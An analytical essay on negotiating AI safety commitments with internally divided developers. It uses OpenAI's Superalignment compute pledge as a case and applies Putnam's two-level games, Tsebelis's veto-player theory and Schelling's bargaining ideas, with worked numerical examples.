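# Negotiating safety commitments with AI developers that are divided internally

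## Who can block a safety commitment inside an AI developer

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, to do or refrain from something specific that reduces a model's risks, such as testing it before release. Regulators, investors, customers, suppliers, partners and independent evaluators sometimes seek such commitments. They usually get the promise from one negotiator who speaks for the developer, but keeping it requires other people. Directors may have to vote, managers have to free up money and chips, and engineers have to do the work. Any of them may have reasons not to. Negotiating with a developer therefore also means dealing with its internal disagreements, as in diplomacy with divided governments or talks with armed movements whose factions want different things.

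### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team, Superalignment, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend). OpenAI promised the team computing power, or "compute", which in practice means time on specialised chips.

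OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), states the promise in two ways. In the opening lines, the company introduces the team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicates the same 20% over four years to the problem of superintelligence alignment, with the new team as the main bet and many other teams contributing. Both versions cover only computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what it would acquire later, and neither includes a schedule.

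*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All six said the team never received anything close to 20% of that base. Its share came from the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and when the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. One source added that nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

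Leike said part of this on the record when he left, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). A figure became public only in 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, the team got around 1 to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware.

Even with that figure, whether OpenAI broke its word depends on when the computing power was due. If the promise meant 5% a year, a little over 4% was due by May 2024, ten months in, and 1 or 2% falls well short, assuming the percentages refer to the same base, which Tech Brew's summary leaves open. If most of it was due near the end of the four years, very little was due by then. Without a schedule, no outside party could have proved a breach before the four years ended in July 2027.

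The team did not last that long. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within a day of each other in May 2024. OpenAI confirmed to CNN that it had begun dissolving the team some weeks earlier and moving its members into other research groups, where it said they would better serve the same aims. Kahn put the team at about 25 people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, then claimed in a longer post that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

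OpenAI addressed the 20% itself that summer, after five senators wrote to the company. Their letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to honour the promise or to give the percentage it was actually spending on safety research. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years. Altman posted the next day that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted by NDTV).

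The promise in the 2024 wording differs from the one OpenAI made in 2023. The compute was originally for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Under the new wording, work on current models could also count towards the 20%.

### Never approved, not carried out, or repealed

Political scientists call a person or body a veto player if an agreement needs their consent to take effect. Internal ratification happens when those inside the company who must approve or carry out a negotiated commitment accept it. These terms help distinguish the quite different events that "OpenAI did not deliver" could describe.

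Perhaps nobody with authority over the compute budget ever approved the pledge as a claim on that budget. The missing formula points this way, since a company that had really decided to hand over a fifth of its chips would presumably have decided when. Or the leadership did approve it, and the managers who ran the allocation then failed to carry it out, one refused request at a time. Or the company approved the pledge and later repealed it. Nobody announced a repeal, but the end of the team and the new wording of August 2024 together come fairly close to one. (Anthropic's withdrawal in 2026 of its pledge to pause development is a much plainer case of repeal.)

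The most likely explanation is probably that OpenAI's leaders approved an aim, never allocated resources to it, and had widened it by the time senators asked about it. This is an outsider's guess, and the minutes or budget papers that could confirm it are not public.

The distinction matters to an outside party because the three failures leave different evidence. If the developer never approved the commitment, there is no vote, no budget line and no named person responsible for it. If the developer approved the commitment but didn't carry it out, there is a written decision against which someone can measure the shortfall. If the developer repealed the commitment, there is a date for the repeal and usually a person who made the decision and can explain it.

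It can be hard to tell which failure is under way. In September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. In November OpenAI signed agreements giving four assessors the access that each one's evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet the pledge, and pointed out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's. The pilot may still lead to the full version, or someone inside may have refused employee-level access. In November outsiders could not have told which.

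### Who holds a veto

A formal veto is a right to block a commitment under a charter, contract or policy. A de facto veto comes from controlling people, money, computing power or schedules, and its holder may have no formal right to block anything. Most of those who can block a commitment have some of each kind of power, but much more of one than the other.

| Who | Formal veto | De facto veto |
|---|---|---|
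| Board of directors | Votes on major policies and contracts; appoints and dismisses the chief executive | Weak if managers keep it uninformed |
| Chief executive | Signs for the company | Decides what reaches the board and which project comes first |
| Safety committee | Can withhold approval of a release, if its charter gives it that power | Can ask for more data and so delay a release |
| Heads of research and product | Usually none over a company-wide promise | Allocate chips and staff; set launch dates |
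| Investors with consent rights | Contract clauses that make certain acts depend on their agreement | Can hold back the next round of funding |
| Suppliers of computing power | Terms of the supply contract | Can slow, reprice or end supply |
| Staff | Usually none | Can refuse the work or leave, singly or together |

If Kahn's sources are right, the executives who ran research and technology turned down Superalignment's requests. They could block the company's public promise through ordinary decisions about who got chips each quarter, without having the right to cancel it.

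The board has strong formal powers, but it can only block what it knows about. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, explains that OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the operating company, and that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures or halt a release. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board seriously doubted whether it could trust what the chief executive told it, and that the structure depended on the leadership keeping directors informed. Her testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), is one side's account in a contested case. How the board uses its powers also depends on who sits on it. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the possibility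 of catastrophic risk seriously, and he may well use the same powers differently from his predecessors.

Investors can hold vetoes that the public never sees. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI in 2019 when Microsoft made its first large investment. According to his notes, which Tech Brew relays from *The New Yorker*, his main safety demand in that deal was a charter clause under which OpenAI would stop competing with any rival that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) and start helping it. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. If that account is right, an outsider who read the charter would have seen a firm commitment but not that Microsoft could block it. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI with computing power, so it fits two rows of the table.

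Staff are unusual because their veto depends so much on how many of them act together. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he returned. Safety researchers who left one by one had no comparable effect. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight departures of safety-minded people by May 2024, two of them reportedly dismissals over alleged leaks, and Fortune (2024) named eight others by August. Each resignation may have embarrassed the company a little, but it also removed someone who would have argued for the compute or used it.

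A faction is a group of people inside the developer who share an aim and act together in internal disputes. Factions don't necessarily have a veto. The Superalignment researchers could ask for chips and complain publicly when they didn't get them, but launches didn't require their consent. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only one of them with enough standing to argue successfully for their share of chips.

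### The firm as a political coalition

None of this is unique to AI. In a 1962 article, *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition*, James March proposed treating a firm more like a political party, whose members make conflicting demands while the executive acts as a broker among them. Economic theory had mostly treated a firm as a single actor whose only goal was profit.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe how managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers bargain over what the firm will pursue. They win one another's cooperation, often with promises about policy rather than money. The goals they agree on tend to be vague, because vague goals are easier to agree on, and the underlying conflict remains. Cyert and March call this the "quasi-resolution of conflict" and describe how firms live with it for years. Each department works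 on its own goal and mostly ignores the others. Departments settle for results that are good enough, which leaves some room for everybody else. Management attends to conflicting goals one after another, so nobody ever has to rank them. Budgets are especially important in the theory because they turn a vague agreement into something a department can hold its colleagues to.

The 20% pledge fits this theory fairly well. It was a policy promise to one part of the coalition, loose enough for everyone to accept, and its four-year window allowed the company to attend to products first and alignment later. It had no line in the budget. But the fit is only weak evidence for the theory, which is flexible enough that it could also have explained Superalignment getting its chips.

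### Does profit decide everything anyway?

There is a serious case for ignoring a developer's internal factions. Training the most capable models costs so much that only very large investors and cloud companies can pay for it, and they expect a return. If they suspect that a developer will leave an expensive model unreleased out of caution, they can take their money and chips to a rival. Developers that sacrifice much profit to safety then fall behind or drop out, and those still at the frontier behave like profit maximisers whatever their employees believe. On this view, a safety commitment lasts only as long as it costs the developer little. The factions affect its wording and perhaps its timing, so an outside party would do better to change what is profitable than to study the factions.

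The pledge is decent evidence for this view, and so is the behaviour of other companies. Axios noted in 2024 that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered teams working on safety and responsibility. Both gave much the same explanation, that the work belongs throughout the company. If developers with different people and charters all move in the same direction, a common pressure explains this better than the internal politics of any one of them.

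Profit explains the direction of the drift better than it explains particular decisions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that in September 2026 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at a real competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Both accounts are the companies' own. A defender of the profit view can also answer that OpenAI's pause followed a run of security incidents, and that avoiding the next one is good business. That may be true, but if pausing and not pausing can both count as maximising profit, the theory no longer predicts what a developer will do,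 and somebody inside has to decide which course is the profitable one. People in the same company disagree about that, partly because they disagree about how likely a disaster is and how soon it would come.

Competition may erode every burdensome commitment over five years, but an outside party often needs only a single test before a release next quarter. Whether it gets that test depends on who controls the release schedule that month.

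Five of Kahn's sources said that Superalignment had more trouble getting compute after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his place in the company. Another said that the trouble had been there from the start. If the five are right, the team got less compute because it lost a powerful ally while the market outside stayed much the same, which profit alone can't explain. The other account would support the profit view, because it would mean the team was short of compute even with the chief scientist at its head. Both accounts could be partly true if the shortage existed from the start and worsened once nobody influential was left to argue against it.

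## Why concessions from outside can fail to produce agreement

A larger offer can fail to win a developer's agreement if it benefits the company without addressing the objections of the people who run it. Outside parties often raise their offer after a refusal because they assume the developer will accept a large enough one. Suppose a customer offers to double the value of its contract in exchange for four weeks of outside testing before each release. The company's revenue would rise, but the head of research would still have to give chips to the testers and the head of product would still miss a launch date, so both would have the same reasons to refuse as before.

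Political scientists encountered this problem in treaties that governments signed but could not get their own parliaments or ministries to accept. Most of their findings also apply to companies.

### Negotiating at two levels

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. At Level I, negotiators for the two sides bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each takes it home to the people who must approve it or carry it out. In practice the stages overlap, because negotiators consult their own side beforehand and sometimes drop a deal they expect to fail at home. Putnam separates the stages to emphasize that any agreement must be accepted at Level II on both sides.

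He uses "ratification" broadly. It includes a Senate vote on a treaty, but also the cooperation of trade unions with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even without a vote. The reported refusals to give Superalignment chips fit this description well.

Level II, the people at home, can only accept or reject the text. If they change it, that counts as a rejection unless the other side agrees. By this test, OpenAI rejected the 20% promise when it reworded it in 2024, but there was no counterpart who had signed the promise and could insist on the original wording.

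A side's win-set is all the agreements that would pass at Level II. The two sides can only agree where their win-sets overlap. Suppose a regulator can accept six weeks of testing or more, and the people inside a developer will accept up to eight. Any deal from six to eight weeks is possible. If the developer adds another approver who will accept no more than seven, the range narrows to six to seven weeks, which favours the developer (Thomas Schelling had already argued that internal constraints can strengthen a negotiator). If the new approver's limit is five, no deal is possible.

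Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States committed to freeing domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. They carried out nearly all of these commitments. According to Putnam, each government already contained a powerful minority that wanted what the other governments were asking for but could not win alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end because his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank opposed it, and the summit gave him a way to adopt it despite their opposition.

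Putnam admits that it is hard to establish what the three governments would have done without the summit. If he is right, though, foreign pressure worked because it helped people who were already close to winning. If nobody in the German government had wanted a stimulus, a larger American concession probably would not have produced one.

### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

People at Level II compare a proposed agreement with what would happen without one, not with the agreement they would have liked best. The less they would lose without a deal, the fewer agreements will pass. Putnam takes this point from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which models voters choosing between a single proposal and a default. People also differ in how much they would lose. Putnam's example is a strike, which a family with two wages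 can risk more easily than a family with one. Likewise, a chief executive who would lose a large contract has more to fear from failed talks than a research head whose budget doesn't depend on it.

Approval rules also affect the size of the win-set. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the United States Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can block it, and the American win-set is smaller than it would be under a simple majority. Similarly, a release policy that needs three officers' signatures will have a smaller win-set than one that needs only the chief executive's.

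Publicity can shrink the win-set by drawing in people who care about the issue but have little to lose if the talks fail. Putnam thinks this happened with the Panama Canal treaty, and that it is one reason diplomats value secrecy. President Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, when he toured the country to win support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it. An outside party that campaigns publicly for a safety commitment takes a similar risk, since it may rouse allies among the staff but also provoke opposition from managers who would otherwise have let the matter pass.

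A negotiator can also veto a deal that his own side would accept. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the Senate and the public would have accepted the treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Similarly, a developer's chief executive who dislikes a commitment may never put it to the board.

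Internal disagreement doesn't always shrink the win-set. Putnam imagines two agreements, A and B, where 45% of voters would accept only A, another 45% would accept only B, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each agreement would then have 55% support, so the negotiator could get either one ratified. If 90% would instead accept only A, B could not be ratified.

This arithmetic depends on a majority vote. If each of the two large groups had a veto, both A and B would fail. Many safety commitments at AI developers are probably closer to the veto case, because they need approval from both the head of research and the head of product. For these commitments, division inside a developer is more of an obstacle than Putnam's example suggests.

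### Promises that the negotiator cannot keep

Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. Voluntary defection is when a party breaks it because it benefits from doing so, and involuntary defection is when the negotiator meant to keep it but ratification failed. In one of his examples, American trade negotiators agreed in the 1960s to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change.

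Theories of cooperation have mostly dealt with deliberate cheating, and their remedies, such as penalties and the prospect of future deals, are meant to reduce the temptation to cheat. The Bonn agreement suggests that cheating is not always the main danger. Germany and Japan had irreversibly enacted their parts more than six months before President Jimmy Carter acted on oil prices. He did so even though the agreement had no clause to protect them if he didn't. During the talks, the other governments had worried much more about whether he could deliver than about whether he would cheat. When a leader may be unable to deliver, a penalty helps only if it falls on the people who are blocking the deal.

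Involuntary defection requires uncertainty. As Putnam points out in a footnote, negotiators who knew exactly what would pass at home would never bring back an agreement that was going to fail. In later formal models of the two-level game, too, incomplete information about what domestic actors want is crucial to explaining failed ratification. In the same models, asking those actors beforehand can make matters worse, because someone who knows that the answer will shape the next offer has a reason to reject a deal they would otherwise accept.

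Negotiators often have bad information. At Bonn they were usually wrong about politics in the other countries, and most American officials did not recognize Schmidt's strategy. An outside party that doubts whether a commitment will survive the developer's internal politics also values it less and asks for more in return, which makes it even harder to win approval for the commitment inside the developer.

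Involuntary defection is a matter of degree in a company. A chief executive can usually overrule or replace a head of research, whereas a president cannot dismiss the Senate. If OpenAI's leaders wanted Superalignment to have its chips and the managers below them refused, the leaders could presumably have intervened. They may have decided that keeping the promise was not worth a fight with those managers. An outside party would call that a choice, although the chief executive may have felt forced into it.

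### How large a concession has to be

A side payment is a benefit given to a particular veto player or faction to win its consent. Putnam argues that its value depends on how much it raises the chance of ratification, regardless of its value to the country as a whole. A trade concession that pleases a committed free-trader in Congress is largely wasted, while a smaller one that wins over an undecided member can decide the vote.

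A simple rule makes this precise. Let T be the total value of a concession to the developer, sᵢ the share of it that reaches veto player i, and Lᵢ the loss that the safety commitment causes that player compared with no deal. Value here can be money, but also staff, chips, standing, or the chance to do the research that someone joined the company for. Player i accepts if

T × sᵢ ≥ Lᵢ.

Every veto player has to accept, so T must be at least Lᵢ/sᵢ for each one who loses. The smallest sufficient concession is therefore the largest of these ratios. If a player who loses has a share of zero, no concession is large enough.

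Here is the rule with invented numbers and a concession of T = 100.

| Veto player | Loss (L) | Share (s) | Receives from T = 100 | Smallest sufficient T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 |
| Head of product | 30 | 0.05 | 5 | 600 |
| Head of research | 20 | 0 | 0 | None |

The remaining 45% of the concession goes to people without a veto, such as shareholders. If these are the only losses, the developer as a whole would gain 100 and lose 60, so a developer that acted as one person would sign, but this one refuses. Raising the concession to 600 would persuade the head of product, but it would also give the chief executive 300 for a loss of 10, and the head of research would still say no. Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, makes the general point about countries that an agreement in the national interest still creates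 losers at home, who can often block it.

Now suppose that the outside party keeps the total concession at 100 but directs more of it to the product division, so that the head of product's share rises to 0.3. It also has the tests run on separate computing power, so that the head of research loses nothing. The chief executive still needs a total concession of only 20, the head of product now needs 30/0.3 = 100, and the head of research has no reason to object. The deal therefore passes with the same total concession that was insufficient before.

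It only just passes, because the head of product breaks exactly even. If the loss were 31 instead of 30, the concession would have to be a little over 103.

The rule also shows how much larger a concession must be when its benefits are badly distributed. If the outside party could divide the benefits however it liked, it would give each veto player a share proportional to that player's loss: a sixth to the chief executive, half to the head of product and a third to the head of research. A concession of 60, the sum of the losses, would then be enough. If the tests had separate computing power, the sum would fall to 40.

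### When insiders disagree about how much

Often the people inside a developer disagree about how much of something the company should do, and nobody is offering compensation. George Tsebelis designed his veto-player theory for this kind of dispute. In the version in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000), every veto player has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. A new policy can replace the existing one if every veto player prefers it. *Veto players in presidential regimes* makes explicit the theory's further assumption that a proposal meets no resistance if it benefits every veto player.

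In another example with invented numbers, three veto players must agree on how many weeks of outside testing to do before a release. The safety committee would ideally have 12 weeks, the chief executive 6 and the head of product 1. If they don't agree, the company will keep testing for 2 weeks, as it does now. The table shows what each would accept, counting a tie as acceptance.

| Veto player (ideal) | If no deal means 2 weeks | If no deal means 20 weeks |
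|---|---|---|
| Safety committee (12) | 2 to 22 | 4 to 20 |
| Chief executive (6) | 2 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
| Head of product (1) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 |
| All three | Only 2 | 4 to 20 |

If the no-deal outcome is 2 weeks, nothing above 2 passes, because 2 is only one week from the head of product's ideal and any increase would be further from it. Suppose instead that a regulator can hold the release for 20 weeks if there is no agreement. The head of product will then accept anything up to 20 weeks, because even 19 is slightly better than the hold. The safety committee sets the lower limit at 4 weeks, because it would rather have the full 20 than 3.

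This example helps to explain Tsebelis's main result, that change gets harder as there are more veto players and they are further apart. If the head of product's ideal were 3 weeks instead of 1, anything from 2 to 4 weeks would pass even without the threat of a hold. Adding a fourth veto player with an ideal of 9 would make no difference, since someone between the committee and the head of product accepts anything they both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The number of people who can block a commitment is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to get, and an outside party learns more by finding the two who are furthest apart.

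*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) examines laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with one or few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, especially when those many players disagreed strongly. But countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, because they passed a lot of minor ones. If developers behave similarly, which nobody seems to have tested, a divided developer might announce many small safety measures but never adopt the expensive ones. A long list of measures would then be weak evidence that a developer can deliver an expensive one.

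When several agreements could pass, the outcome depends a lot on who makes the offer. Tsebelis explains that someone who can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal picks the option they like best among those the others will accept. Under the threat of a 20-week hold, the head of product would propose 4 weeks of testing, the chief executive 6 and the committee 12. An outside party that wanted as much testing as possible could propose close to 20. A regulator that threatens a hold but lets the product division draft the plan could end up with only 4 weeks.

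The no-deal outcome is also hard to change by agreement once it lies between the two extremes. If it were 8 weeks of testing, the head of product would refuse anything longer and the committee anything shorter, so the company would test for 8 weeks. An outside party that can set the no-deal outcome at 8 weeks can therefore get 8 weeks without an agreement, but the three will not agree to more.

### Four remedies

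The acceptance rule can take in the no-deal outcome as well. Let dᵢ be the amount by which an outside party makes that outcome worse for player i. The player then accepts if

T × sᵢ + dᵢ ≥ Lᵢ.

A larger offer raises only T. An outside party can also change the terms to reduce the loss, redirect the benefits to raise the share, change the no-deal outcome to raise dᵢ, or change who holds a veto so that the condition no longer applies to player i.

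**Changing the terms** makes most sense when the loss comes from a detail that the outside party doesn't care about. The testers need computing power, but it doesn't have to come from the research division. The IMF did something similar in Italy in 1977, when unions and left-wing parties opposed its demands for austerity. Putnam recounts that its negotiator spoke to them directly and rebuilt the proposal around long-term investment and recovery without giving up the short-term demands. The Communist Party supported the new version at first, then withdrew because its moderate and doctrinaire wings disagreed. A veto player that is itself an organisation, such as a board committee, can split in the same way, so it may have to get its own members to ratify its consent.

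When most of a concession goes to people who would have agreed anyway, the outside party gives up less by redirecting the benefits than by enlarging them. But the developer usually decides how to divide what it receives. If the head of product's 30% depends on the chief executive passing it on next quarter, the head of product has to believe the chief executive will do so, and the outside party has added another internal promise that might be broken.

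**Changing the no-deal outcome** works only if it affects the person blocking agreement. In the first example, the head of product needed a concession of 600. If failed talks meant a delayed launch that left him 26 worse off, agreeing would leave him only 4 worse off than failed talks, and a concession of 4/0.05 = 80 would be enough. A threat that hurt only the chief executive, who already agrees, would achieve nothing. Putnam similarly advises governments to aim trade retaliation at the uncommitted.

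School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence that defaults change what people approve. Until 1987, if voters rejected a district's proposed levy, school spending could fall to a very low level or to zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept spending from falling below the previous year's dollar amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that this sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with a low default. School boards and voters differ greatly from AI developers, but because the policy changed the default, the case is more informative than a comparison of places that always had different defaults.

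**Changing who holds a veto** is the most thorough remedy. Tsebelis describes how the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that a hostile parliamentary majority wanted. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In the European Union, governments replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting after 1987, and within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. They changed the rule because they wanted to complete the market, so the new rule was not the only cause. In the testing example, removing the head of product's veto would allow anything from 2 to 10 weeks, but removing the chief executive's would change nothing.

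A head of product will resist losing the right to set launch dates for much the same reasons that he resists the testing, and probably harder, since the next commitment would also go through without him. Removing his veto therefore requires a person or body above him that has the authority to reassign the decision and is willing to use it.

### Where the model is too simple

These calculations all treat preferences as fixed, but Putnam argues that outside pressure can change opinion at home, an effect he calls "reverberation". One reluctant German accepted the stimulus in 1978 because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organization of central banks, supported it. Pressure can also cause a backlash, particularly when it comes from someone whom people at home see as an adversary. Putnam thinks backlash is less common than persuasion, partly because foreigners hold back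 when they expect a backlash. The cases he can observe therefore make pressure look more effective than it would be on average. For a developer, a warning from evaluators whom the research staff respect might do more than a payment, because it could persuade the head of research that giving up chips is less of a loss. The same warning from a rival's ally could well make the head of research more reluctant to give them up.

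The rule also assumes that everyone knows the losses. Usually only the veto player knows his own loss, and he has a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the outside party knows only that the head of product's loss is between 20 and 40, with every value equally likely. A concession of 100 with a share of 0.3 gives him 30, so it has an even chance of passing. To be certain that it passes, the outside party would have to raise the concession to about 133 or the share to 0.4.

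Losses also change over time. A four-week delay that was a loss of 30 to the head of product when the company signed might be a loss of 50 once a rival has announced a competing model. If his veto is formal, this may not matter, since he has already consented. If it is de facto, he can block the commitment whenever it needs his staff or his schedule, so the acceptance rule has to hold each time. Superalignment depended on a quarterly compute budget, which gave its opponents several chances a year to block it.

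People sometimes turn down offers they know would benefit them. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* describes laboratory experiments in which one player could pay another to avoid a costly conflict. Binding payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received a binding offer rejected it when in theory they should have accepted. The offers were also more equal than the theory predicted. An offer that leaves the head of product no better or worse off while the chief executive gains 40 may therefore fail for reasons that the rule leaves out, such as resentment.

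Finally, the rule treats each veto player's gains and losses separately and assumes that they don't trade favours across issues. Tsebelis makes a similar exclusion. He accepts that such trades happen, but says that once a theory includes them, almost any outcome becomes acceptable and systematic analysis becomes impossible. Mayer builds his analysis around these trades. Factions that can link issues can make side payments among themselves, and he finds that this can profoundly affect the bargain with the other side.

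In the first example, the three veto players together lose 60 and receive 55% of whatever the outside party concedes. Under the original rule, no concession would be enough, but if the three could compensate one another freely, a concession of 60/0.55, or about 109, would be. The chief executive might compensate the head of research by promising first claim on the next delivery of chips. But the head of research has to trust that promise, which depends on a budget that the company will revise before the chips arrive. The original rule is too pessimistic about companies where people keep such promises to one another, but it is probably about right for companies where they don't.

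## Telling a real internal veto from a bargaining claim

If outside parties improve their offers whenever someone inside a developer can block a deal, the developer has a reason to invent a blocker. A negotiator can easily say that the investors would never agree. Sometimes that is true, but the outside party usually has no quick way to check.

### Why it can pay to have no choice

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why a negotiator may want less freedom. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer can announce that he won't pay more than $16,000, but a seller who knows what the house is worth to him has little reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to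 him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

A board of directors can hold a negotiator to a limit, as the bet does. In another version of the example, the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A developer's chief executive uses the same tactic by saying that the board has approved at most six weeks of outside testing. In the earlier testing example, an extra approver with a limit of seven weeks improved the developer's terms. The developer gets the same advantage if the regulator wrongly believes that such an approver exists.

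The tactic works only if the other side can see the limit and nobody can easily lift it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. If the buyer pays $16,000, the third person collects nothing, so he gains by accepting. The bet protects the buyer only if the third person is hard to reach or refuses to deal. An outside party that can talk to a developer's board or investors can likewise try to persuade them to lift a limit.

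People also create real limits on purpose. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks until the officials could no longer accept a lower wage even if they wanted to. He adds that an observer can seldom tell whether someone planned such a tactic, used it by instinct or stumbled into it. A developer's internal veto can likewise be real even if the developer chose to create it.

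### When a constraint helps and when it backfires

The "Schelling conjecture" is political scientists' name for the idea that needing approval at home strengthens a negotiator. Some evidence outside the models supports it. Meunier and colleagues, writing about trade talks between the European Union and the United States, credit many European successes to the EU's unusual institutional constraints. This is an interpretation of cases that also differed in many other ways, so it supports the conjecture only modestly.

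Iida's formal analysis in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) finds that a domestic constraint may or may not improve a negotiator's terms. Negotiators who don't know what their own side will approve may still expect to do better on average than they would without the constraint, so they can rationally accept some risk that their side will reject the deal.

Outside parties have constraints too, such as statutes and ministers. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) models talks in which both negotiators need approval. If one has a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither needed approval. With incomplete information, this result can reverse, and the talks can last so long that both sides end up worse off than they would be without constraints.

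*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, 2005) studies negotiators who bind themselves by making public demands. A public demand gives a negotiator leverage if backing down would hurt them at home. But when backing down would hurt both sides about equally, each does best by publicly demanding a lot whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had made a public demand. This could happen to a chief executive who tells reporters that his board will never allow outside testing and a minister who has promised parliament that no model will be released without it.

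How much a constraint helps a negotiator also depends on who imposes it. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, finds that a nationally elected president gains from needing approval, while an executive can lose if the constraint comes from legislators who answer to other people. By analogy, a chief executive who wants fast launches may gain little from a board that insists on caution, because he has to give the board some of what it wants. If he invents the objection, he avoids that concession. Some negotiators should therefore gain more from bluffing than from having a real veto player behind them.

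In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys lets the people who must approve a deal reject an offer they prefer to no deal because they expect a better one in the next round. The need for approval then helps the negotiator in a wide range of cases, even if the approvers would prefer any deal to none. The exceptions involve very impatient negotiators and benefits that are hard to divide. This complicates testing a veto, because a board that badly wants an agreement may still genuinely refuse the first offer.

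*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models hawkish leaders whose voters judge them on what they are likely to do next. In the model, the hawks' bargaining advantage can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both sides and, in extreme cases, to accept worse deals than doves would get.

### Offering to satisfy the alleged blocker

Suppose a developer's negotiator refuses six weeks of outside testing because, he says, a large investor would never accept the delay. The outside party can offer to deal with the investor's objection directly, for example by compensating the investor for the delay or writing to ask for consent. The offer helps the negotiator if the veto is real, since it removes the obstacle, but if he is bluffing it only takes away his excuse.

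In an invented example, 50 of 100 such negotiators have a real veto behind them. Among those with a real veto, 80% accept the offer, compared with 20% of the others.

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Real veto (50) | 40 | 10 |
| No veto (50) | 10 | 40 |
| Share with a real veto | 80% | 20% |

An outside party that initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should therefore move to 80% after an acceptance and to 20% after a refusal. An acceptance multiplies the odds by four, so if only 20% of such claims were true, it would raise the probability to just 50%.

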